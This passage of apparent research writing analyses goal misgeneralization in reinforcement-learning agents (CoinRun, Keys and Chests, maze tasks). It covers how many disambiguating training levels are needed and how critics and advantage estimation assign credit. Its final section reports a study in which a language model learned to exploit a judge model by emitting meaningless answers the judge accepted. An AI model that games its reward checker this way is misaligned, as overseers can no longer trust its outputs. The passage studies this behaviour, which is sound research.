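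Developers can also get more out of each success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes collecting successful attempts and training on them repeatedly as supervised targets, so one deliberately collected coin could serve as a label many times. Methods can also give more weight to rare successes. MaxRL does this, and in the maze experiments it did better with 4 attempts per maze than a standard method did with 128. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this line of work. But these methods need at least one success, and they can't distinguish a coin the agent went for from one it ran into.

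More usable feedback doesn't guarantee better behaviour. In a further experiment, *Why2Speak* substantially increased the amount to test whether its models had merely received too little, but performance still levelled off.

For CoinRun, the reply is somewhat convincing even without these methods. Each of Langosco and colleagues' agents played at least 200,000 episodes, the number if every episode had run to the time limit. If 2% of those had randomly placed coins, that would be at least 4,000 episodes, and about 200 of them would be successes even if p stayed at 0.05. Waterbirds has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land.

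The value of p may also have been highest when it mattered most. An untrained agent has no habit of running right, and a coin at a random spot is usually closer to the start than one at the far end. Suppose a beginner reaches the random coins in 3% of its attempts and the distant ones in 1%. The random-coin levels would then supply

0.02 × 0.03 / (0.02 × 0.03 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 6%

of its early successes, three times their share of the levels. The beginner would find most of these coins by accident, but before it has a proxy goal, an accident doesn't reinforce one. It may instead help the critic connect the reward with the coin and not with the wall.

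This explanation of the 2% result remains a guess, because nobody has reported p for the random-coin levels during training. Researchers could test it by adding the same 2% of levels only after an agent has learned to run right. If the explanation is right, p would start much lower, and the agent should need a larger share of these levels or much longer training to change its goal.

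## Long episodes, what gets counted and where credit goes

PPO trains on individual steps, so a long episode counts for more than a short one, and the agent's behaviour largely determines how long an episode lasts. The same setting, such as "random coins in 2% of levels", can therefore produce very different training data at different times. The long delay between an action and its reward also makes it hard to tell which steps the agent learned from.

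### Four shares of the same data

The disambiguating share α, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues define it, is a probability over levels. If every new episode draws its level at random, as in CoinRun, the share of episodes is also α. (The two come apart when a training program deliberately replays some levels more often than others.) The share of time steps also depends on how long episodes last. If disambiguating episodes last D steps on average and ordinary ones last N steps,

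share of steps = α · D / (α · D + (1 − α) · N)

A narrower share counts only the steps where the proxy goal and the intended goal require different actions, because only those steps can distinguish the two goals.

An invented example shows how far the four can diverge. Suppose 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin, which lies 50 steps from the start, and ordinary episodes last 100 steps. An agent that only goes right passes the random coin, reaches the wall at step 100 and pushes against it until the game ends at step 1,000. Its random-coin levels supply

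0.02 × 1,000 / (0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 100) = 20 / 118 ≈ 17%

of all steps. An agent that goes for the coin finishes those levels in 50 steps, and the share drops to 1/99, or about 1%.

The two goals call for the same actions until the right-running agent passes the coin. They call for different actions on all 950 steps after that, because an agent pursuing the coin would turn back. Suppose that in the coin-taking agent's episode they differ on only five steps, where it has to jump onto a ledge to reach the coin instead of running underneath.

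| What is counted | Agent that misses random coins | Agent that takes them |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 2% | 2% |
| Episodes | 2% | 2% |
| Time steps | 17% | 1% |
| Steps at which the goals disagree | 16% | 0.1% |

Over 200 million training steps, the first agent would play about 34,000 random-coin episodes and the second about 40,000. Those episodes would contain about 34 million steps for the first agent and 2 million for the second. A classifier's minority fraction doesn't vary in this way, because each picture counts as one example whether or not the model classifies it correctly.

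The 17% depends on the time limit. Cobbe and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 steps in the original game and reported that episodes lasted 100 steps on average. Langosco and colleagues give no limit for their modified version, but Armstrong and colleagues describe a 1,000-step limit in their rerun of the experiment. The page *coinrun videos*, which has recordings from Shah and colleagues' version, also shows agents that miss the coin and eventually time out with no reward.

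Even with that limit, 17% is an upper estimate, because it assumes the agent always misses the coin and never dies. Armstrong and colleagues' agent took 59% of random coins by accident. If those episodes lasted 50 steps and the other random-coin episodes ran to the limit, random-coin levels would account for about 8% of the steps. Deaths would lower the figure further.

### When extra steps help

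The changing share of steps resembles automatic upweighting of the levels where the agent fails. Those levels take up more of each batch while the agent misses coins, and shrink to a small part of the data once it collects the coins. Their share would rise again if the agent later began to ignore coins. The T-Maze had no such safeguard, because an agent that forgot the signal kept to its usual routes and lost no reward.

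This safeguard depends on how long failed episodes last. If a chasm just beyond the coin killed every agent that missed the coin, failed episodes might last 60 steps, and random-coin levels would supply about 1.2% of the data instead of 17%. So the same mistake could produce quite different batches in two games with the same α.

An agent that spends 900 steps at a wall sees nearly the same image each time and can get a reward only if it wanders back to the coin, so those steps are not equivalent to 900 different minority pictures. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reports an extreme case of long but useless experience. The test used eight games, including CoinRun, each with a single level chosen to be so hard that random play almost never reaches a reward. After 200 million steps on such a level, PPO's average return was still zero in every game.

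But the steps at the wall may be useful to the critic, which has to learn that a wall without a coin is worth nothing. Suppose an ordinary episode spends its last 10 steps near the wall, with the coin in view. Among all the steps near a wall, the share without a coin is then

0.02 × 900 / (0.02 × 900 + 0.98 × 10) ≈ 65%

or about 43% if the agent misses only 41% of the random coins. Levels that are 2% of the total can thus supply most of the critic's evidence about walls. At the start of a level, which every episode passes through once, they still supply only about 2%. The share depends on where in the level one counts.

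### How credit reaches an earlier step

A decision that separates the two goals may come long before its reward. Suppose an agent can jump onto a ledge that leads to a coin 50 steps later, or run underneath it towards the wall. Discounting hardly weakens the link between the jump and the coin, since a reward 50 steps away keeps 95% of its value with γ = 0.999. PPO's method of estimating advantages weakens this link much more.

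That method is generalized advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts with the critic's prediction error at each step. If V(s) is the critic's prediction in situation s and r is the reward,

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The error is positive when things turn out better than the critic predicted a moment before. The advantage of an action adds up this error and all later ones, with weights that shrink at every step:

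advantage = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. Langosco and colleagues used 0.95, so γλ is about 0.949, and the weight on an error 50 steps ahead is

(0.999 × 0.95)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.07

| Steps ahead | Weight from discounting alone | Weight in the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 59% |
| 20 | 98% | 35% |
| 50 | 95% | 7% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.5% |

The extra factor reduces noise from the many events between the jump and the coin, most of which have nothing to do with the jump. As Schulman and colleagues explain, errors much more than 1/(1 − γλ) steps after an action, here about 20 steps, have little effect on the credit it gets. If the coin is much further away than that, the jump's credit for it depends mostly on the critic's value estimates.

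Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1 and the agent jumps onto the ledge 5% of the time. A critic that recognizes the coin predicts about 0.05 before the jump and 0.95 after it. The prediction error of 0.90 comes immediately, and all of it is credited to the jump. A critic that can't recognize coins predicts 0.05 all the way along the ledge. Its prediction error of 0.95 comes only at the coin, and 7% of that, or about 0.07, is credited to the jump. The same success on the same level therefore reinforces the jump about 13 times as strongly with the first critic as with the second. With the second critic, most of the credit goes to the last few steps before the coin, when the agent may have had little left to decide.

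Developers can reduce this dependence on the critic by raising λ. At λ = 0.99, the weight 50 steps ahead is 58% instead of 7%. At λ = 1, the estimate is right on average however poor the critic is, but it is much noisier. Schulman and colleagues found that values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best in their control tasks, most of which were simulated robots learning to walk or stand up. They judged these values by reward, and the same range may not be best for learning which goal to pursue.

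### What the critic has to learn from a miss

A missed coin is harder to learn from than a collected one because the resulting failure comes so late. In the example, the agent passes the coin at step 50 and times out at step 1,000. The weight on an error 950 steps ahead is practically zero. The program also collects data in rounds of 256 steps, so the episode spans about four rounds. By the time the episode ends, the program has already used and discarded the data from the step where the agent passed the coin. When a round ends mid-episode, PPO uses the critic's prediction in place of the reward still to come.

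A critic that predicts a reward at the wall can make this worse. Its prediction rises as the agent runs towards the wall. Running past the coin therefore produces positive errors, just as running right does on an ordinary level, and these errors reinforce the mistake.

To correct this, the critic must first learn that a wall with no coin brings no reward. Its prediction then falls when the agent reaches such a wall, perhaps 50 steps after passing the coin, and about 7% of that drop reaches the decision. The decision gets the full penalty only once the critic has also learned to lower its prediction as the agent passes the coin. The first stage may be slow because the usual PPO implementations train the critic partly on its own next predictions. During 900 uneventful steps at the wall, they mostly compare each wrong prediction with another that is just as wrong.

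A critic that can't tell two kinds of level apart also has to average them. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, study what this does to a policy trained on many levels at once. If q(s) is the share of visits to a situation s that come from disambiguating levels, the critic's best prediction is

V(s) = q(s) · V(disambiguating) + (1 − q(s)) · V(ordinary)

The weights are shares of visits, not of levels, so they change as the policy changes. In the wall example, q would be 2% at the start of a level and up to 65% at its end.

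The average can even cause training to discourage a correct action. One of Liu and colleagues' examples has two environments and three possible actions, and the first action is best in both. The rewards for the three actions are 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in the high-reward environment, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the low-reward one. An agent that chooses about evenly among the actions averages roughly 0.55 across both environments. In the low-reward environment, the best action earns 0.4, which is below that average, so training makes it less likely. In the high-reward environment, the worst action earns 0.8, so training makes it more likely. These errors cancel on average, and the agent still finds the best action eventually, but learning may be much slower and less steady.

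Liu and colleagues then gave the critic, but not the policy, the identity of the current level as an input. Across the 16 games of the Procgen collection, which includes CoinRun, their better design raised the combined score on unseen levels by 40.8%. The games were not designed to separate a proxy goal from an intended one, so the result concerns skill. It does show that how a critic pools levels can matter a good deal even when the levels stay the same. The reversal shouldn't occur in CoinRun, because every coin gives the same reward and collecting one never brings less than the critic predicted. It could occur in a game whose disambiguating levels offer less reward.

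### Two proxies in one agent

When a CoinRun agent was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, its critic's predictions rose near the end whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues also mapped which parts of the screen most affected those predictions. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though enemies and saws sometimes showed up too. They treat the maps cautiously, as a sign that the wall matters more but not as proof that the coin has no effect. Their comparison of images with and without a coin is better evidence because it measures the coin's effect directly.

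The policy ran through the passable end wall all 114 times. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall would have stopped there or come back after overshooting. With that many tries and no exceptions, the true rate of stopping or turning back is unlikely to be above about 3%.

The policy learned only to go right, although it was trained on predictions that favoured the wall. A likely reason is that moving right raised the prediction throughout training, and the episode ended when the agent took the coin at the wall, so the policy never had to learn where to stop. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy and the critic have different inductive biases, and they warn that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the right one.

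The policy and the critic disagreed even though they shared most of their network, including the layers that process the screen image, and differed only in the layers after those. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that when the two have separate networks, the policy's network specializes in information relevant to choosing actions, and the critic's in predicting reward and how the environment changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that when they share a network, features good for predicting returns may be poor for choosing actions. Neither arrangement guarantees that what the critic learns reaches the policy in the same form.

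A single α can't describe the data for both the policy and the critic, because a level is disambiguating only relative to a particular proxy. If the coin always lay at the far right, behind a wall that the character could pass through, going right would still collect every coin, so α would be zero for the policy's proxy. Stopping at the wall would collect none, so α would be 100% for the critic's proxy. Levels with randomly placed coins work against both proxies, which may be one reason so few of them were enough.

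The policy may not have had a feature for the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a similar agent ask an expert for help when it was unsure which action to take. The agent asked most often at the far right wall, where it got stuck because the coin wasn't there, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of a level.

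Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the test levels to choose at each step whether the agent or the expert acts. The controller that saw the screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other controller, which saw only the agent's internal features, called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. They infer that the features don't represent the coin.

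This evidence is indirect because many coins lay on ledges, where calling for help may have worked well enough. It also fits poorly with Langosco and colleagues' baseline, which suggested a slight attraction to visible coins. If the inference is right, though, the network has to learn to detect coins from the first random-coin episodes before the critic can use coins to pass credit back to earlier steps.

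### Keys and chests

In CoinRun, the agent reaches the wall and the coin together, once per episode. Langosco and colleagues built another game, Keys and Chests, in which the agent encounters its proxy at least as often as the reward. They adapted it from Heist, a Procgen maze game in which the player needs coloured keys to open locks. In their version, the agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, and only opening a chest gives a reward.

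The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It also sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it already held. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

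Collecting spare keys first need not reduce the return much, because a delay of 100 steps lowers the value of the last chest by only about 10%. But the average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training. Unless the test mazes contained less reward, the agent must have left some chests unopened.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because keys are less sparse than rewards. An agent has to pick up a key for every chest it opens, and a beginner will pick up many that it never uses. The prediction errors suggest a further reason. In the training mazes chests are plentiful, so each new key will probably lead to a reward. An accurate critic therefore raises its prediction by nearly 1 when the agent takes a key. When the agent later opens a chest, it gets a reward of 1 but has one key fewer, so the prediction falls by about as much:

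taking a key: δ ≈ 0 + 1 = 1

opening a chest: δ ≈ 1 − 1 = 0

Most of the positive credit therefore goes to collecting the key. The policy still learns to open chests, because wandering off with an unused key would lower the critic's prediction. The critic is working as Schulman and colleagues intended, moving credit from a delayed reward to the action that made it possible. An accurate critic may help the agent learn the proxy in Keys and Chests, whereas an inaccurate critic helps explain why the agent might not learn to pursue the coin in CoinRun.

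Counting levels is of little use in this game because the count depends heavily on which goal is considered. Under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition, every training maze would be disambiguating for the goal "collect keys", since an agent could collect them all without opening a chest, but hardly any would be for the goal "collect every key and open chests along the way". In later versions of the game, mazes with few chests count as disambiguating, which fits the mistake Langosco and colleagues observed.

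Counting decisions explains that mistake better. The agent needed to learn when another key is worthless. In a training maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, no key is ever worthless, because even an agent with every key can open only half of the chests. So the share of training steps that could teach this was zero, however many mazes the agent played. To raise that share, a designer would need mazes in which the agent at some point has a key for every remaining chest and can still see another key.

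## How the share needed varies between tasks and training runs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a version of Keys and Chests that includes mazes with spare keys and controlled how often those mazes appeared in training. They did the same in two simpler tasks. Comparing the three tasks shows whether a share that works in one environment also works in another.

### Three mazes

In each task a mouse moves through a grid of 13 by 13 cells, about a quarter of them walls. An episode lasts at most 128 steps.

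| Task | What earns reward | Ordinary level | Disambiguating level | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys |

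The share of disambiguating levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%. For comparison, some agents trained on no disambiguating levels and others trained only on them. All agents trained with PPO on newly generated levels (domain randomization), for 400 million steps in Keys and Chests and 200 million in the other two tasks. The researchers measured the average return on 256 disambiguating levels.

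The agents kept failing on these levels until the share reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, while about 1% was enough in Cheese on a Dish. Both figures are rough because the tested shares span four orders of magnitude, but imprecise measurement is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between such similar mazes. The 2% that worked in CoinRun falls between these figures, though a smaller share might also have worked.

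A low return could also mean the mouse was getting lost. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They tested the agents on ordinary levels, where the agents did well at every share, except the Keys and Chests agents trained only on disambiguating levels, which had never seen a maze with few keys. The researchers also scored the agents on the proxy goal, for instance by giving a point for reaching the corner. The proxy return was high where the real return was low. For Keys and Chests, they counted the keys the mouse carried, since it can use only three in a maze with three chests.

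The stated shares are slightly off because walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese. This happens in about 18% of the ordinary levels of Cheese in the Corner, where a few walls can seal the corner, but in only about 7% of the disambiguating ones. A level that nobody can solve teaches nothing about cheese. At a stated share of 10%, the share among solvable levels is

0.10 × 0.93 / (0.10 × 0.93 + 0.90 × 0.82) ≈ 11%

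which is far too small a correction to explain the gap between the tasks.

The way failures end may explain part of it. In Cheese on a Dish, touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that picks the wrong object can start again at once. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that finds no cheese in the corner may wait there until step 128. Each round of training ran 256 mazes side by side for 128 steps. If each maze kept its level for the whole round, a mouse making ten-step trips would get about a dozen attempts at a level with a separate dish but only one at a level with the cheese away from the corner. (On the same assumption every level supplies 128 steps whatever the mouse does, so the share of time steps stays equal to α, unlike in CoinRun.)

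The two proxies also differ in how much the mouse has to unlearn. A mouse that goes to the dish has already learned to find an object that moves from maze to maze and only has to switch objects, whereas a mouse that goes to the corner may never have needed to look for an object. Nobody has tested either explanation.

### Making the proxy easier to see

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one cause directly. The network in Cheese on a Dish receives the maze as a stack of grids, called channels, each marking the location of one kind of object. The cheese has one channel, while in the main experiment the dish had six identical ones, which the researchers added to encourage the mouse to learn the proxy.

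A simplified calculation shows why copies matter. Suppose one unit of the network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. On an ordinary level the cheese and the dish are in the same cell, so all seven channels have a 1 there, and training changes all seven weights by the same amount:

response to the dish = 6 × change per weight

response to the cheese = 1 × change per weight

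When the two objects are apart, the unit responds six times as strongly to the dish as to the other object. If each object had one channel, the unit would respond equally to both.

The results fitted this picture when the researchers varied the number of dish channels. With a single channel, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small shares, and extra channels made it much more prone to misgeneralize. The 1% threshold therefore depends partly on the use of six channels. Some of the robustness with one channel would appear even at a share of zero, because the two objects are then interchangeable and an agent that had never seen them apart would have no reason to prefer the dish.

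This agrees with the first lesson from classifiers, which was about informativeness. But the closest supervised case is Bayat and colleagues' experiment, because neither the dish nor the cheese is noisy here, and extra copies of the dish only make the dish quicker to learn.

### Training for longer

A threshold measured after 200 million steps may only reflect how far learning has progressed by then. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training to 1.5 billion steps in Cheese on a Dish, with three runs per setting. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. At lower shares, further training helped less and less, and the agents had not fully recovered by the end.

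The agents trained at the lowest shares also encountered very few disambiguating levels, so their results don't show that there is a share below which an agent never learns the intended goal. With 256 new levels per round, 200 million steps contain about 1.6 million levels and 1.5 billion steps contain about 11.7 million.

| Share | Training steps | Disambiguating levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
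| 1% | 200 million | About 15,600 | Goes for the cheese |
| 0.1% | 200 million | About 1,600 | Still misgeneralizes |
| 0.1% | 1.5 billion | About 11,700 | Has recovered |
| 0.01% | 1.5 billion | About 1,200 | Has not fully recovered |

Every row is consistent with the mouse needing several thousand disambiguating levels in total, whatever their share of training. By the end of training, the agents at 0.01% had seen fewer of these levels than the agents at 0.1% had seen while still misgeneralizing. Finding out whether the 0.01% agents would ever recover would require training them for perhaps ten times as long again.

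The supervised formula for the delay leads to the same rule. At small minority fractions the factor 4m(1 − m) is close to 4m, so a tenfold smaller share should weaken the push towards the core feature about tenfold and make learning take about ten times as long. The results for Cheese on a Dish are compatible with that, although something else may also contribute to the reported slowdown at low shares. At 0.1%, about 77% of rounds contain no disambiguating level (0.999 to the power of 256), so on average the agent trains for more than three rounds on only ordinary mazes for each round that could correct it. It is unknown whether the agent loses some of what it learned from one such correction before the next.

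This experiment can't separate the third lesson (count) from the fourth (delay), because when every level is new, longer training also means more disambiguating levels. An experiment that replayed a fixed set of disambiguating levels could separate them.

### How far the reward moves

The share also leaves out how different the disambiguating levels are from the ordinary ones. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in a square region at the top right, and varied the side of the region from 1 tile to 16. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which analyses one of these agents, describes the cheese as lying on a random free tile within the region. If every tile were free, the share of training mazes with the cheese away from the exact corner would be

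1 − 1/n²

for a region of n by n tiles. That is 75% for n = 2 and 96% for n = 5. Compared with the 10% that was enough in Cheese in the Corner, even the smallest of these regions should have been ample.

Training with the cheese placed in a larger region around the corner made the agents better at finding it anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

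A slightly different proxy would explain this. An agent that goes to the top right and then looks around for cheese loses almost no reward in any of these mazes, so the disambiguating share for that proxy is close to zero, compared with 96% for "go to the exact corner". In Cheese in the Corner, the disambiguating levels were much rarer, but the cheese in them could be anywhere, so they distinguished the intended goal from both proxies. A designer who measures α against one suspected proxy may therefore find a high share while the agent learns a similar proxy for which the share is much lower.

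The CoinRun agent of Shah and colleagues seems to contradict this, because it learned to go for coins everywhere after training with coins placed within the last 20% of the level. In a maze 25 tiles wide, a 5 by 5 region also covers 20% of each side, yet that was apparently too little. One likely reason is that the CoinRun screen scrolls with the character, so a coin near the end of a level looks much like a coin in the middle. The maze agent sees the whole maze at once, so cheese at the bottom left appears in a part of the image where there was never any cheese during training.

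Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a similar restriction in Cheese in the Corner. They kept the cheese in the disambiguating levels within a region around the corner and varied the region's size. Domain randomization did badly at every size, including the largest, where the cheese could be anywhere. The share of disambiguating levels was presumably too low for the task even with full variety, so the experiment can't show how much variety matters when the share is high enough.

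Another of their tests shows that an agent can learn the intended goal in some places and not in others. They took one trained agent per setting, kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, and moved the cheese to each of 122 positions. Agents trained on a higher share of disambiguating levels reached the cheese in more positions, but some agents still missed it in certain positions. An agent that reaches the cheese in most positions can therefore meet a threshold based on average return and still fail every time the cheese is in one particular part of the maze.

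### The order of training

All of these agents trained on a random mixture of ordinary and disambiguating levels. Brown and Young instead trained their 298 agents in one or two stages, each with a single goal object such as a red cross. For 108 agents, the mazes contained only the goal object, while the other 190 also trained with a distractor, a second object that brought no reward. Brown and Young then had every agent choose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs, with 100 episodes per pair.

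An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses pursued crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The second stage did nothing to correct this preference. Its mazes contained no blue diamonds, so an agent that pursued both objects did just as well as one that pursued only crosses. The second stage therefore had α = 0 for the goal "go to crosses or blue diamonds", and the result doesn't show that a proxy resists correction.

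If the two goals shared a feature, the first also inhibited the learning of the second. Brown and Young explain both effects with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Each stage raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, which they estimate at about 1.4. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, the colour and the shape each gain half of what is missing:

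gain per feature = (1.4 − current value of the goal object) / 2

Starting from zero, this gives the following values.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red crosses | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

In the second row, the agent already values red when it first meets red crosses, so there is less left to learn and "cross" gets only half the value it gets in the third row. "Diamond" keeps its full value because nothing lowers it. Reversing the order swaps the values of the two shapes. If the goals shared no feature, as with blue diamonds and red crosses, each feature would end at 0.7 in either order. This matches Brown and Young's finding that order had strong effects only when the two goals shared a feature.

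The full model also lets features differ in how quickly the agent learns to value them. The fitted model predicts that an agent starting from zero will put about 87% of the object's value on shape if it trains on black crosses, but about 56% on colour if it trains on red diamonds. Which feature becomes the goal therefore also depends on the competing feature, as it does for classifiers.

Brown and Young tested how much order matters by fitting versions of the model that left something out. They measured the gap between predicted and actual choices.

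| Version | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.368 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 |
| Uses both stages but ignores their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |

The version that leaves out order keeps 99% of the full model's improvement over guessing, whereas the version that leaves out the first stage keeps only 76%. For these agents, what they trained on mattered far more than when they trained on it.

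The average understates how much order can matter, though. Only 40 of the 108 agents trained without distractors had two different goals that shared a feature, and order should make little difference to the rest. When Brown and Young fitted the model on single-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage ones, ignoring order raised the error from 0.185 to 0.202, a much larger difference than in the table. A designer who trains in stages can't assume that order is harmless if the stages overlap, as ordinary and disambiguating levels of the same game always do.

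These experiments did not vary α, so they don't settle what would happen if a game's disambiguating levels all came in one block. They do suggest that the block would need levels containing both the intended goal and the old goal's object. An agent loses time in those levels by going to the wrong object, whereas levels with only the intended goal may leave the old goal in place.

### The same training, a different goal

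Brown and Young trained each agent once. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to see how much a single run's result can depend on chance. They began with the maze in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels, differed between runs.

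Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a flaw in the original test. Shrinking the image to the size the network receives made the lines vanish about half of the time, but the gems only about 20%. The agent could therefore often see only the gem, which may have inflated its apparent preference for colour. They redrew the objects, used small mazes of 5 by 5 cells without dead ends, and cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem.

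They then trained 100 agents on yellow lines and tested each on 1,000 new mazes. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the test line was green, many agents chose it and others chose the yellow gem. Both groups moved through the maze competently.

The likely cause is how the image encodes colour. It has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the green channel can see a green line and tends to prefer it to the gem, whereas one that relies on the red channel may barely notice the green line and so chooses the gem. Both agents do equally well in training. Whether an agent seems to prefer colour or shape therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of channel. In a simpler version with black backgrounds,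 an agent's choice between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

This helps explain why Langosco and colleagues' agent seemed to prefer colour while Brown and Young's agents preferred shape. A yellow line shares two channels with a yellow gem but only one with a red line, so colour had an advantage similar to the one the dish got from its extra channels. In Brown and Young's mazes, red, green and blue objects each used only one channel.

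Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still moved competently. At that rate, a researcher who trained eight agents would have less than a 2% chance of seeing this outcome.

All of these agents trained with α = 0 for the features in question, so the study doesn't show how many disambiguating levels would make them agree. Its results do affect how far one can trust a measured threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained eight agents per setting in Cheese in the Corner and reported averages. Even if all eight pursue the cheese at some share of disambiguating levels, the true failure rate at that share could be as high as 31%, because eight successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). With three runs, as in the longer training, it could be as high as 63%. An average return halfway between success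 and failure could also come either from agents that each find half of the cheese or from a mixture of good and bad agents.

### Directions and numbers

In Sagawa and colleagues' artificial dataset, the break-even minority fraction equals the error rate of a classifier that uses only the core feature. The cheese in these mazes is never misleading, so going for it has an error rate of zero, and by the same rule any share above zero should favour the intended goal. The agents needed between 1% and 10%. The difference must come from how easily they could learn each goal, and researchers have no formula for calculating the required share from ease of learning. The first lesson therefore gives the right direction, as the dish channels show, but not the right share.

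The number of disambiguating levels needed also varies between tasks. At a share of 1%, the mice in Cheese in the Corner met about 15,600 disambiguating levels and still went to the corner. If CoinRun's random coins lay in 2% of a fixed set of levels, about 2,000 such levels were enough in that game, although the agent played each of them many times. More levels did help in Cheese on a Dish, but the number needed in one game is a poor guide to the number needed in another.

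None of these experiments tests the second lesson, about memorization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues always used new mazes, and nobody varied the size of the network together with α. The closest evidence comes from the region experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which used 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent could in principle have memorized where the cheese was in some of those levels, which might be another reason it needed such a large region.

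Of the supervised results, the delay comes closest to carrying over to reinforcement learning in size as well as direction, because training time in Cheese on a Dish is compatible with the supervised formula. But this evidence comes from one task with three runs per setting. The formula also predicts only that a share of 0.1% should take roughly ten times as long as a share of 1%, and doesn't give the time for either. Qiu and colleagues' 20% threshold doesn't reappear in the mazes.

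Across these tasks, the share needed ranged from at most 0.1% in Cheese on a Dish, with long training, to more than 20% for Yang and colleagues' tool-using language model. A designer who used a figure from the wrong task could be off by a factor of more than 100.

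## Whether a target share can guide the design of training environments

Because these thresholds are so far apart, a designer can't simply copy a share of disambiguating levels from another task. The designer could calculate a minimum share for the task at hand and build it into the training distribution, or leave the share open and have the training program search for levels on which the agent does badly.

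### Planning a share in advance

To plan a share, a designer has to know the proxy goal, the agent's success rate p on disambiguating levels and the number of levels that the training budget allows. If the agent plays each level once, the expected number of useful rewards is

rewarded disambiguating episodes = levels played × α × p

In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 200 million training steps cover about 1.56 million levels. With a planned share of 1% and a success rate of 5%, this gives

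1,562,500 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 780

so about one level in 2,000 would reward the agent for pursuing the intended goal where the proxy fails.

A log of rewards would contain more than 780 rewarded episodes. Suppose a mouse heading for the dish runs into the cheese by chance in 10% of its attempts. That adds 15,625 × 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 1,480 rewarded episodes, all of which reinforce going for the dish. A designer who counted every reward on disambiguating levels would overestimate the number of useful ones almost threefold.

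The designer can't work out from the formula whether 780 is enough. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured something close to this in a language model. They trained a small model on maths problems and used a second model to judge its answers. Such judges wrongly accept some meaningless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The small model almost never produced these by itself, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that contained 14 such patterns, each in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They then measured how often the model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. The product of these two rates and the 256 answers per training step is the expected number of rewards per step, which they call exposure.

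In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit a pattern. The first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs. The model learned to exploit a pattern after earning between 234 and 804 rewards from it, and the time this took was roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's exposure.

These patterns are ways of cheating, but a policy-gradient method reinforces them in the same way as intended goals. The table uses 500 rewards as a round number and shows the share of disambiguating levels that a maze designer would need.

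| Success rate on disambiguating levels | Share needed with 200 million steps | Share needed with 1.5 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 0.64% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 3.2% | 0.43% |
| 0.1% | 32% | 4.3% |

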